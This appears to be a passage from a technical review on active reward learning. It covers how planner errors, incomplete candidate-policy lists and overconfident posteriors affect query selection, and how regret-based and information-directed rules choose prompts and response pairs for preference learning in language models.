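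A small planner error can produce a high score. The sum of the two regrets is A's lead over B under reward 1 minus its lead under reward 2. If B were worth −40 under reward 1, the sum would be $50 - 3 = 47$, although the planner would still have lost only 3. A real dispute in which each policy leads by 10 under its own reward function would have a sum of 20 and, with equal probabilities, would score lower than the false dispute created by the planner's error.

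An exact planner never produces a negative regret, so the robot can detect the mistake from the −3. Setting it to zero would make matters worse by raising the sum from 1 to 4. The robot should instead replace B with A as its policy for reward 2. Using ratios happens to give a slightly negative sum here ($0.4 - 0.43$), but only because of the particular values. If B were worth 8 under reward 2, the sum would be $0.4 - 0.25 = 0.15$.

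Planner errors can also mislead other rules. In the food gridworld, a planner might return a clumsy route that reaches the corn but misses the cherry. This route is never the best one, because more food is always better there. But the difference between it and the apple route has a variance of $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$, compared with 2 for the difference between the two good routes, so the information-directed rule would select the pair containing the clumsy route. If only single-food ratings were available, the rule would then choose the question about the cherry, which it was designed to avoid.

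A value-of-information rule could even calculate that an answer does harm. Suppose the planner finds A for the average of the two reward functions, with a return of 10. If the robot then learned which reward function was true, the planner would give it A or B, for an average of 8.5. The computed value of the answer is −1.5, while its real value is zero. (Expected policy divergence would count the switch to B as a genuine change in behaviour.)

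### A table of stored paths

Wilde and colleagues ran into this kind of planner error in Driver and Extended Driver. They planned with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that improves a path gradually and can stop at one that isn't the best overall. To reduce the harm, they computed a set of paths in advance. Whenever the optimizer returned a path for a weight vector, they compared it with every stored path and used a stored one if it had a higher return under those weights.

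Lindner and colleagues used the same fix for Driver, with their candidate policies as the table. The check is fast because the return of a stored path is a weighted sum of its features. For 200 paths, the agent computes 200 such sums without running the simulator.

In the example above, the repair works if the table contains A. The robot compares 10 with 7 under reward 2 and replaces B with A. It then has the same policy for both reward functions, so the false dispute disappears. But suppose the best stored path is C, which is worth 7 under reward 1 and 8 under reward 2. The robot replaces B with C, and the regrets become 3 and −2. Their sum is still 1, so the question is just as useless as before, even though the robot has a better path for reward 2.

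The robot can prevent this by adding every path the planner finds to the table, since the planner already found A for reward 1. Adding paths doesn't help if the planner never finds A. If it returned B for both reward functions, there would be no dispute or negative regret to warn the robot, which would lose 4 or 3 by using B.

It's hard to tell how much these errors mattered in practice. In Mobile, where the maximum-regret rule did very well, the planner always found the best path. But the rule also did well in Extended Driver, which used the imperfect optimizer and the table, so good results don't require an exact planner.

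### Errors that repeat in every round

An occasional planner error wastes a question or two, but a systematic error can last forever. *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Wang and Chen, 2018) shows this with a learner that repeatedly picks one of three options, whose average rewards are 0.9, 0.82 and 0.7. In each round, the learner draws a plausible value for every option and passes these values to an optimizer that guarantees only an option worth at least 80% of the best. The optimizer returns the third option if it meets that standard, otherwise the second if it does, and otherwise the first.

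Suppose the learner knows the second and third options well but hasn't tried the first. The value it draws for the first option can't exceed 1, and 80% of 1 is 0.8, so the second option always meets the standard. The optimizer never returns the first option. Whenever the drawn value is below 0.875, the third option also meets the standard, and the learner picks the worst of the three. The learner never gets evidence about the first option, so its belief about that option never changes and its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

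The optimizer in this example is artificial. *The Hardness Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Greedy Oracle* (2021) points out that it suits only this one problem, and proves that Thompson sampling does learn with a common greedy optimizer, which builds a solution piece by piece. Total regret, measured against what the greedy optimizer can guarantee, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *When Combinatorial Thompson Sampling meets Approximation Regret* (Perrault, 2023) gives a more general condition on the optimizer that leads to a similar result. How well Thompson sampling learns therefore depends on which mistakes the optimizer makes, as well as how large they are.

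The danger is smaller in reward learning, because the agent doesn't have to use a policy to learn about it. The agent can also learn about A from ratings of states that A shares with other policies. However, if the planner misses A for every reward function, more accurate rewards won't put A on the candidate list.

### What better planning costs

The corridor experiments give the clearest figures for computing time. Lindner and colleagues varied how many times the agent redrew its candidate policies over 20 ratings, and reported running times for the fewest and the most redraws.

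| Method | Swimmer regret | Swimmer time | Ant regret | Ant time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed, 20 updates | 2.4 ± 0.8 | about 40 hours | 2.2 ± 0.8 | about 40 hours |
| Information-directed, 4 updates | 2.8 ± 0.7 | not reported | 5 ± 1 | not reported |
| Information-directed, 2 updates | 5.1 ± 0.6 | not reported | 8 ± 1 | not reported |
| Information-directed, 1 update | 7.6 ± 0.8 | about 20 hours | 12 ± 1 | about 10 hours |
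| Random selection | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 2–3 hours | 15 ± 1 | 2–3 hours |

Four updates worked almost as well as 20 for the swimmer, but the ant needed the frequent updates more. Repeated planning accounts for about half of the swimmer's 40 hours and three quarters of the ant's time. Lindner and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the calculations needed to score the questions, so a faster planner alone wouldn't close it.

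Forty hours of computing for 20 ratings is two hours per rating. A person can rate a short clip in seconds, so this much computing is hard to justify unless the person's time is very expensive or they can't give many ratings. The neural version takes 80 hours, compared with 20 hours for its rivals, but that is easier to justify because it covers 1,400 comparisons, at about three and a half minutes each.

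Rules that replan for every possible question need far more computation. Driver has 19,900 possible questions, so if planning takes one minute, replanning for just one possible answer to each would take about two weeks to choose a single question. Lindner and colleagues left expected policy divergence out of the corridor and MuJoCo experiments for this reason. Choosing from a table of stored policies instead of replanning would make such rules practical, but they could then consider only the policies in the table.

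### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the quality of the planner while keeping the acquisition rule fixed. Bakshi and Bose vary the planner but don't test any rule for choosing questions. Varying the update count in the corridor experiments changes how current the candidates are, not how well the planner optimizes each one.

Lindner and colleagues came closer to measuring this harm when they tuned the neural version on HalfCheetah. They gave each candidate policy ten million training steps in total, divided among 10 to 1,000 updates. The best choice was 100 updates of 100,000 steps. With 1,000 updates, the candidates would have matched the agent's latest beliefs more closely, but each would have had only 10,000 steps to adapt to a new reward function. Because the number of updates affects both, the result doesn't show how many questions the agent wasted on badly trained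 candidates.

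## What if the candidate policies leave out the best one?

Even an exact planner can miss the best policy, because it finds policies only for the reward functions it receives. If none of the reward functions that the agent draws ranks the best policy highest, that policy won't be a candidate. The agent then asks about differences among the other candidates, and may never ask the question that would show that a better policy exists.

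### A food that no listed route reaches

In the earlier version of the food gridworld with a third route to a plum, the robot asked about the plum because all three routes were on its list. If the list holds only the apple and corn routes, with the same variances, the plum's entry in $\mathbf{f}^{\pi_1} - \mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}$ is zero. A question about the plum alone then has no information gain if beliefs about the foods are independent.

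After the robot has compared the apple with the corn, the best next question for this list is to repeat that comparison, which reduces the variance of their difference from 0.22 to 0.12. The difference between the apple and the plum still has a variance of 1.53, but no pair on the list shows that difference.

Correlations between rewards can help. If the robot believes that people who like corn tend to like plums, with a correlation of 0.5, then a rating of the corn also reduces the variance of the plum's reward from 1 to 0.8. This reduction is incidental, because the acquisition rule doesn't count it when calculating the value of the corn question.

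The list doesn't have to contain the best policy, as long as two of its policies differ in the right place. Suppose a map has ten junctions, and at each one the left and right turns are equally likely to be better, independently of the others. That makes 1,024 policies, and five random draws include the best one about 0.5% of the time. But at any given junction, at least two of the five policies take different turns 94% of the time. The plum is a harder case because only one route reaches it.

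### How often do random draws miss a policy?

If a policy is optimal with posterior probability $p$, then $n$ independent Thompson sampling draws with an exact planner all miss it with probability

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

| Probability of being optimal | 3 draws | 5 draws | 29 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 17% | 0.003% | below 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 59% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 90% | 56% | 36% |

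The Gaussian version of information-directed reward learning draws five candidate policies by default, so it will usually miss a policy that has a one-in-ten chance of being the best. The agent would need 29 draws to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. It can also spread the draws over time. If it draws ten fresh sets of five and the policy's probability stays at 0.1 throughout, all 50 draws will miss the policy only 0.5% of the time.

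The probability that a Thompson draw selects a policy doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a risky route has a 2% chance of returning 100 more than a safe route, and otherwise returns 10 less. Finding out which is true is worth $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, but five draws include the risky route less than 10% of the time. In another task, two routes differ in return by 1, and each is equally likely to be better. Finding out which is better is worth only 0.5, but five draws include both routes 94% of the time.

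### What redrawing the candidates achieved

These miss rates may help explain why regret fell in Lindner and colleagues' corridor tasks when the agent replaced its candidates more often. The third column below applies the formula above to a policy with a constant 10% chance of being optimal, assuming the default five draws per update.

| Updates | Total draws | Chance of never drawing the policy | Regret, Swimmer | Regret, Ant |
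|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.003% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 12% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 35% | 5.1 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 59% | 7.6 | 12 |

Regret rises with the chance of missing the policy, but the number of draws is probably a smaller part of the explanation than how the posterior changes as the person answers. Those changes matter a great deal in a corridor. If one draw in 16 gets as far as the fifth cell before any ratings, as in the earlier example, only one in 512 produces a policy that reaches a goal nine cells from the start. A set of 100 policies drawn at the start would include such a policy only 18% of the time. Once the ratings have settled the first few cells, nearly every new draw gets past them, and the candidates begin to differ further along.

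The study didn't test an agent that drew 100 candidates once and never replaced them. That test would separate the two effects. If fresh beliefs matter most, this agent should do much worse than the one with 20 updates, even though both would plan for the same number of reward functions.

A single update was enough to beat random selection, the best of the baselines, and took a quarter to a half of the computing time of 20 updates. The ant's lead of 3 isn't large, though, given margins of error of 1 on each figure. The first candidates probably differ mainly near the starting cell, so the agent learns how to set off and then has no candidates that would lead it to ask about the rest of the corridor.

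### Other ways to build the list

Wilde and colleagues drew 200 weight vectors at the start of their Driver experiment and kept the same set throughout. A sample that large almost never misses a policy with a 10% prior chance of being the best, and it misses one with a 1% chance only 13% of the time. But if each answer is free of error and rules out half of the remaining vectors, seven answers leave only one or two. The robot then has almost nothing left to compare, even though many weight vectors that it never sampled may still fit the answers.

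The lists of 5 to 32 paths in Mobile may be long enough because many weight vectors share a best path there. In a task where the best path changes smoothly with the weights, 32 paths would leave wide gaps.

The neural version of information-directed reward learning keeps three candidate policies and trains them further for newly drawn reward functions. If a policy is optimal for 10% of the reward functions that could be drawn, three draws miss it 73% of the time. But with 100 updates the agent makes 300 draws in a run, so unlucky draws are a minor problem. The candidates' earlier training may be a bigger one. A candidate that has learned to hop starts its next round of training from hopping, and it may only learn to hop better when the new reward function favours running.

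With elimination, the agent instead starts with every policy and drops one only when the evidence shows that it can't be the best. Suppose the plausible values, relative to the average food, are 0.9 to 1.5 for the apple route, −0.3 to 0.3 for the corn route, and −2 to 2 for the plum route. The agent drops the corn route because its best case is below the apple route's worst case. The plum route stays because nobody has asked about it, so that route's range is still wide enough to include the best value.

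Lindner and colleagues compare their method with RAGE, a 2019 bandit algorithm that builds its list in a similar way. RAGE keeps a set of plausibly optimal options and ensures that the largest gap between the best option and any option in the set shrinks exponentially from round to round. Elimination keeps unlikely but valuable options that a few random draws would miss. But plain elimination requires the agent to list every option first, which is impossible for the roughly $10^{70}$ policies of a 100-cell gridworld.

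More recently, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a single policy on a distribution of reward functions so that it would mix the behaviours. In a small demonstration task, the policy chose the best action under each reward function with probability proportional to that function's weight. Adding a bonus for randomness, a standard way to make policies more varied, also spread out the choices, but it gave probability to many actions that were bad under every reward function.

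The proportions are the same as in Thompson sampling, so five samples from such a policy would still miss a 10% behaviour 59% of the time. Unlike in Thompson sampling, though, drawing another sample takes no further training, so drawing 29 would be practical. The demonstration doesn't show whether the samples would work as a candidate list, since an acquisition rule also needs separate visitation frequencies for each behaviour.

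### Two things that limit the harm

The agent's final policy can be one that was never on the list of candidates. After the last question, Lindner and colleagues' agent and Wilde and colleagues' robot both plan again from scratch, using their average estimate of the reward.

In the food gridworld, suppose the robot has learned the exact values of the apple and the corn but has never asked about the plum. If it can choose only between the two listed routes, it can expect its last food to be worth 0.56 more than an average food. If it plans over all three routes, it takes the plum route whenever the apple and the corn are both below average, and it can expect 0.68. If it also knew the plum's value, it could expect 0.85. Planning over all three routes therefore recovers about two fifths of the value the robot would otherwise lose because the list is incomplete.

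The other safeguard is a wide prior. A reward that nobody has asked about keeps its full variance, so new draws still sometimes favour it. Suppose the robot now knows that the apple is worth 1 more than an average food and that the corn is worth less. The table shows how often new draws would favour the plum route.

| Standard deviation of the plum's reward | Chance that the plum beats the apple | Chance that five fresh draws include the plum route |
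|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% |
| 3 | 37% | 90% |

With a standard deviation of 1 or more, a route that the first list missed has a good chance of appearing on the next one. The agent loses this protection if it never redraws its list or if it is more certain than the evidence justifies.

### When the posterior is too sure of itself

Exact posteriors are rarely available for large models, so agents sample from approximations. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies what happens when the approximation is wrong. The learner in the paper repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward.

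In their example, the first of two options is better, with an average reward of 0.6 against 0.5. But the learner initially expects 0.1 from the first option and 0.9 from the second, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With exact sampling, its first draw favours the better option about 13% of the time. If the approximation shrinks every standard deviation to 30% of its correct value, the chance falls to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000.

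A list of five candidates drawn from the narrow distribution would almost always miss the better option, compared with half the time for the wider one. Drawing ten fresh sets from the narrow distribution would barely help, because those 50 draws would still include the better option only about 0.4% of the time.

Over 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each, the learner with the narrow approximation mostly stuck with the worse option. An approximation that was too wide also increased regret, because the learner tried the worse option more often than necessary. This second mistake does less harm in reward learning, because an agent that plans for a far-fetched reward function wastes computation and perhaps a question, but doesn't have to use the resulting policy.

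Phan and colleagues also prove that in some problems, even a slightly wrong approximation can make the learner avoid the best option forever, so its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens when the rewards of the worse option reveal nothing about which option is better, so the learner never gets the evidence that would correct it. The robot that keeps comparing apple with corn likewise gets no evidence about the plum.

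Their remedy is to choose at random now and then. The probability of doing so has to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that random choices never stop. A probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ meets both conditions and gives about five random choices in the first 100 rounds and ten in the first 10,000. The average loss per round then falls to zero, even if the approximation is very poor. The proof covers certain measures of error, including the one that variational inference, a common approximation method, minimizes. It doesn't cover approximations that keep giving a bad option a constant share of the draws.

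The natural counterpart in reward learning would be to ask an occasional random question. A random question about the plum would give the robot evidence that it could never have requested by choosing questions from its list. Lindner and colleagues used random questions only as a separate baseline, so their experiments don't show whether mixing in a few would help.

### Keeping neural candidates different

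The usual way to represent uncertainty about a neural reward model is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same answers from different random starting points. If their predictions are too similar, planning for each network produces nearly the same policy.

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found this in simulated navigation and walking tasks. They trained a small population of policies, each on a different reward function from an ensemble. In a navigation task, the reward functions looked very similar and the policies' paths overlapped heavily. In the walking and running tasks, the population performed much like the method of Hu and colleagues, which trains one policy on one reward estimate and doesn't model uncertainty.

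Their own method instead trains every policy on the same learned reward $r_\phi$ and pays all but one of them to be different. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state $s$ and estimates the probability $q_\psi(i \mid s)$ that policy $i$ produced it. The reward for policy $i$ is

$$r_\phi(s, a) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_i \geq \alpha R_{\text{ref}}] \cdot \log q_\psi(i \mid s).$$

One policy, the anchor, maximizes only the learned reward, and its return is $R_{\text{ref}}$. The others receive the extra term only while their return $R_i$ is at least $\alpha = 0.9$ times the anchor's. With three indistinguishable policies, $\log q_\psi$ is about −1.1, and it rises to 0 when the discriminator can always tell them apart. After each round of questions, all policies restart from a copy of the anchor, and the extra term stays off at first so they can adapt to the new reward estimate.

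The table shows part of the navigation results, as the average true return and standard deviation over five runs. Higher returns are better.

| Task and number of questions | Population with diversity bonus | Population with reward ensemble | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation, 4 | −211 ± 59 | −321 ± 95 | −406 ± 165 |
| 2D Navigation, 10 | −127 ± 19 | −116 ± 14 | −112 ± 24 |
| PointMaze, 8 | 19 ± 4 | 30 ± 57 | 31 ± 37 |
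| PointMaze, 20 | 146 ± 29 | 107 ± 75 | 111 ± 14 |

The bonus helped when the fewest questions were asked in one task and when the most were asked in the other. Five runs with such widely spread results can't establish how the effect depends on the number of questions, but the pattern isn't simple. The ensemble also did better than the single policy after four questions in 2D Navigation, which suggests that its members may briefly differ in useful ways.

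The diverse population's clearest gain over the single policy came on a simulated walker, when the program answering the questions chose at random between clips whose returns were within 10% of each other. The population reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for the single policy. With error-free answers, the two methods performed about equally well, so part of the benefit seems to come from showing people clips they can tell apart.

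This kind of diversity isn't quite what a candidate list needs. The discriminator rewards any visible difference, including differences that don't matter under any plausible reward function. The 90% threshold also excludes policies that look poor under the current estimate but could still be the best. If the robot values the apple at 2 and the unrated plum at 0, the plum route is far below the threshold. The threshold also assumes positive returns. If the anchor's learned return is −100, the threshold is −90, so another policy has to beat the anchor before it gets any bonus for being different.

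Other recent work tries to make the ensemble itself more reliable. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) reports that ensemble members can collapse to identical predictions, and adds a training penalty to counter this. It also tests each member on the newest answers before retraining and resets those that do badly. *RewardUQ* (2026), which covers reward models built on language models, keeps each member's parameters close to their random starting values so that the members don't all converge on the same solution.

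*RewardUQ* also warns about meaningless disagreement. Suppose one member values the apple at 1 and the corn at 0, while another values them at 11 and 10. Both predict the same answer to every comparison, but the standard deviation of each food's reward is about 7. A rule based on each reward separately would therefore treat them as highly uncertain. The extra 10 cancels in the difference between two policies' returns if both policies run for the same length of time.

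Sampling from a better posterior would address the problem more directly. With an ensemble of five, the agent keeps the same five draws for the whole run. Zhou and Biyik's method can draw as many reward functions as needed, because it confines the uncertainty to a few hundred directions in parameter space. They used 100 draws for their method and five networks for the ensemble, but their method still predicted held-out preferences best when they limited every method to five. In a test on one walking task, it also had the lowest calibration error, meaning its stated probabilities came closest to the actual frequencies of the answers.

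Good predictions of answers don't guarantee a varied list of policies, and Zhou and Biyik didn't build such a list. To build one from their 100 reward functions, they would still need to run the planner once for each. Their approximate posterior also has a single peak, so if the answers so far fit either a fast, direct driver or a slow, careful one, the peak will be at one of them or at a compromise that fits neither.

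## How do regret-minimizing rules choose prompts and responses for language models?

Choosing questions is in one respect simpler for a language model than for a robot, because the exchange can end once the model responds to a prompt, with no later states to plan for. Researchers treat this as a contextual dueling bandit. The prompt is the context, the possible responses are the options, and in each query a person sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. A policy's return is the average reward of its responses. Given a list of candidate responses, the learner can find the best one under any reward function by scoring them all, without a planner.

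Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, build such a list by having 30 language models from 12 families answer every prompt. An acquisition rule picks two of the 30 responses, and a judge (in their experiments, a large language model) compares them. As with candidate policies, no rule can pick a good response that isn't on the list.

### From comparisons to a trained model

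Developers use the comparisons in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model $r(x, y)$, which gives a number to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the answers, so the predicted chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is $\psi(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))$, with $\psi(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. They then adjust the language model $\pi$ to maximize

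$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the version from before this training. Adjusting the model is the planning step, which takes a lot of computation and is only approximate.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}$. Solving for the reward and subtracting two responses gives

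$$r(x, y) - r(x, y') = \lambda \left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right].$$

The language model's probabilities therefore imply a reward difference between two responses, and developers can fit those probabilities directly to the comparisons. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the model has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another. The implied reward difference is 0.14, so the model predicts that a person prefers the first response 53% of the time.

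Neither method estimates how uncertain the rewards are, but most acquisition rules require this estimate. Melikidze and colleagues compute it with an ensemble of small networks that share a frozen language model. The average of the networks' predictions is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation is the estimated uncertainty.

### Regret during questioning and regret afterwards

Bandit research usually adds up regret over the whole querying period. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, use the cumulative dueling regret,

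$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(y^* \succ y_t) + P(y^* \succ y'_t) - 1}{2},$$

where $y^*$ is the best option and $y_t$ and $y'_t$ are the two that the learner shows in round $t$. A round costs nothing if both options are as good as the best, and up to one half if both would always lose to it. This is a sensible measure when the people answering are also the users, because every bad response wastes someone's time.

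Paid annotators don't depend on the responses they compare, so for them the final policy is what counts. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the usual definition of final regret in this field, which takes the worst prompt:

$$\max_x \Big[\max_y r^*(x, y) - r^*(x, \pi(x))\Big].$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi(x)$ is the response that the final policy chooses.

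A learner with low total regret can also produce a policy that does well on average. If prompts keep coming from the same distribution and the learner's total regret after 10,000 rounds is 300, then one of its earlier policies, picked at random, has an average regret of 0.03 per round. This limits the regret averaged over prompts, but not the regret on the worst prompt. A good final policy doesn't imply low total regret, though, because a learner can finish with an excellent policy after comparing mediocre responses in every round, which makes its total regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

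Some papers instead use "regret" to model how people judge. In that model, a person compares two trajectories by how far each falls short of the best decisions available, rather than by total reward. Someone might then prefer skilful driving in heavy traffic to careless driving on an empty road, even if the careless driver arrives sooner. Such a model would replace the Bradley-Terry formula for total reward, but it doesn't tell the learner which question to ask.

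### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the learner has four responses to a prompt. The table shows each response's estimated reward, its standard deviation, and the bounds one standard deviation above and below the estimate. The last column gives the chance that the response has the highest reward when the learner draws a reward for each response independently from a Gaussian distribution.

| Response | Estimate | Deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of being top in a draw |
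|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 62% |
| B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 32% |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 6% |
| D | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −1.2 | 0% |

Double Thompson sampling draws a full set of rewards twice and takes the top response from each draw. The two draws have the same top response 49% of the time, and comparing a response with itself would provide no information. If the learner discards these pairs and draws again, it compares A with B 78% of the time.

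The other two rules use bounds on the chance that one response beats another. Melikidze and colleagues compute the upper bound by taking the first response's reward at its highest and the second's at its lowest, and the lower bound the other way round:

$$\overline{p}(y \succ y') = \psi(\overline{r}_y - \underline{r}_{y'}), \qquad \underline{p}(y \succ y') = \psi(\underline{r}_y - \overline{r}_{y'}).$$

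InfoMax picks the pair with the widest gap between these bounds. It ignores how good the responses look.

| Pair | Bounds on the first response's chance of winning | InfoMax score | Share of double Thompson sampling's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.38 to 0.71 | 0.33 | 78% |
| A and C | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.39 | 14% |
| B and C | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.46 | 8% |
| C and D | 0.67 to 0.96 | 0.30 | 0% |
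| B and D | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.05 | 0% |
| A and D | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.04 | 0% |

InfoMax selects B and C. C is the most uncertain response, and its outcome against B is harder to predict than its outcome against A or D.

Pásztor and colleagues' MaxMinLCB rule treats the choice as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader is the response whose lowest bound against any opponent is highest. A's lowest bound is 0.38, against B. The lowest bounds for B, C and D are 0.29, 0.06 and 0.02, all against A. A is therefore the leader, and the follower is B, the response that might do best against A.

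The pair depends on how wide the learner makes the bounds. Once they extend more than about 2.2 deviations, C's upper bound exceeds B's, so MaxMinLCB compares A with C instead. MaxMinLCB therefore chooses the follower optimistically, since a response can become A's strongest rival because the learner knows little about it.

If the estimates are right, comparing A with B adds 0.02 to the cumulative dueling regret, while comparing B with C adds 0.18. In this example, A and B are also the best pair to compare for the final choice, because an error-free answer to "A or B?" raises the expected reward of the response the learner would pick by 0.12, compared with 0.04 for "A or C?" and 0.01 for "B or C?".

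That calculation covers only one prompt and assumes that the four rewards are unrelated. Melikidze and colleagues ask for one comparison per prompt, so an answer is useful mainly because it improves the reward model's predictions on other prompts. Suppose C is the only response in which the language model admits it doesn't know something. Learning whether people like that could improve the choice on thousands of prompts, and then the InfoMax question might be the best of the three.

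### How far the guarantees reach

Pásztor and colleagues prove that MaxMinLCB's cumulative dueling regret grows no faster than $\gamma_T \sqrt{T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ comparisons could provide about the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $\gamma_T$ grows roughly like $d \log T$, so average regret falls towards zero. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward function belongs to a class defined by a known kernel and has a known limit on its complexity. The method also extends to prompts that arrive at random.

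Their bounds apply to the difference between two options. Melikidze and colleagues instead combine separate bounds for each response, which can exaggerate the uncertainty. InfoMax could therefore waste questions on cases where the networks differ on every reward but agree on each comparison, a meaningless disagreement that *RewardUQ* warns about.

Wu and Liu (2016) introduced double Thompson sampling for a finite set of options, where the algorithm learns from how often each option beats the others. Its no-regret guarantee means that average regret per round tends to zero. InfoMax follows work by Saha (2021) on rewards that are linear in known features. According to Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax's guarantee limits how many comparisons the learner needs to identify the best response, so it doesn't cover regret during learning. These proofs motivate the language-model versions but don't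 apply to them, because none shows that an ensemble of neural networks gives valid bounds or samples.

### Adding information to expected reward

Information-directed sampling makes the trade-off between good responses and informative ones explicit. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose a policy in each round by maximizing

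$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}_t\big] + \frac{\eta}{2}\, I_\pi(\chi; \text{data from round } t).$$

The first term is the expected return, and the second is the information that running $\pi$ should provide about a learning target $\chi$. The person then compares a trajectory from the chosen policy with one from a fixed baseline policy.

Suppose the information term for each of the four responses is the information gained about its reward from a numerical rating with noise variance 1. This is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \sigma^2)$, or 0.35 nats for C and 0.04 for A. A has the highest total until the weight on information, $\eta/2$, reaches about 5, and C does above that. In the theory, $\eta$ grows with the square root of the planned number of rounds, because a longer run gives the learner more time to use what it learns.

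Qi and colleagues set $\chi$ to a simplified copy of the environment. They divide all possible environments into $K$ groups, so that the best policy for one member of a group has nearly the same return in every other member. The learner then only has to find the right group. This leaves out some details that don't matter for the decision, but not all of them, because members of a group must have similar rewards and transitions in every state, including states that no good policy visits. In the food gridworld, people who disagree strongly about pears would fall into different groups. The faster version of the algorithm drops the groups and measures information about the whole environment, which makes its second term close to a parameter-information rule.

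The baseline policy can make learning very slow. If it always produced D, the learner would have to rank A and B by how often each beats D. Under the estimated rewards, A beats D 97.1% of the time and B beats D 96.4% of the time. Ranking A and B correctly with 95% probability would then take about 8,700 comparisons, but only about 270 if people compared A with B directly.

The guarantee doesn't show this cost. For $T$ rounds of $H$ steps each, Qi and colleagues limit the Bayesian regret, which is cumulative regret averaged over the prior, to

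$$\alpha \sqrt{T H \log K} + T\epsilon + T_0.$$

Total regret includes the chosen policy's regret but not the baseline's. Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance within a group, $\alpha$ measures how widely returns and rewards can vary, and $T_0$ is a constant independent of $T$. For a single-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is at most 2. If a million groups are enough for $\epsilon = 0.01$, total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 840 plus $T_0$. When the reward is linear in $d$ features, the bound grows like $\sqrt{dT}$, ignoring a factor for the range of possible weights.

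The proof assumes answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, a limited class of environments, and a posterior that eventually settles on the true environment. The last assumption doesn't specify how long this takes, so the thousands of extra comparisons with a poor baseline would presumably be counted in $T_0$.

One step of the proof also appears to need a further argument. The information term includes the numerical rewards in each round, although the learner never sees them. The proof then bounds the total information by $\log K$, as if the learner remembered all of it. If people answered by tossing a coin, the learner would learn nothing about the rewards, yet the term could count the same unseen information again in every round.

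### Which prompts are worth asking about?

A learner with more prompts than it can afford to ask about also has to choose among them. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pick the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. They describe each pair by a vector $\mathbf{z}$, the difference between the two responses' features, and assume that the true difference in reward is $\mathbf{z}^\top \boldsymbol\theta^*$. As Zhao and Jun describe it, the score is

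$$\sqrt{\mathbf{z}^\top H_t^{-1} \mathbf{z}},$$

where the matrix $H_t$ adds up the information from earlier comparisons. A pair scores highly if its features differ in a direction that few comparisons have tested.

This score doesn't depend on which response looks better, but reducing it everywhere still limits final regret. Suppose the learner knows every reward difference to within 0.1 and picks the response with the highest estimated reward. The best response's true reward can then exceed that of the chosen response by at most 0.1. Das and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, and their bound on the worst prompt's regret shrinks roughly like $d/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

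Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Active Exploration*, use a score closer to the decision. For each prompt, they subtract the highest lower bound of any response from the highest upper bound:

$$\max_y \overline{f}(x, y) - \max_y \underline{f}(x, y).$$

Here $f$ is a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen one. The learner picks the response with the highest upper bound on $f$ and compares it with a random response.

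The two scores can lead to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has an excellent response, valued at 3.0 ± 0.1, and a poor one whose value is much less certain, at −2.0 ± 2.0. Another prompt has two similar responses, valued at 1.0 ± 0.3 and 0.9 ± 0.4. Das and colleagues' rule would tend to choose the first prompt, because its reward difference is more uncertain. Applying Mehta and colleagues' formula directly to these rewards gives 0.2 for the first prompt and 0.6 for the second. A question about the second prompt is more useful, because the best response to the first is already clear.

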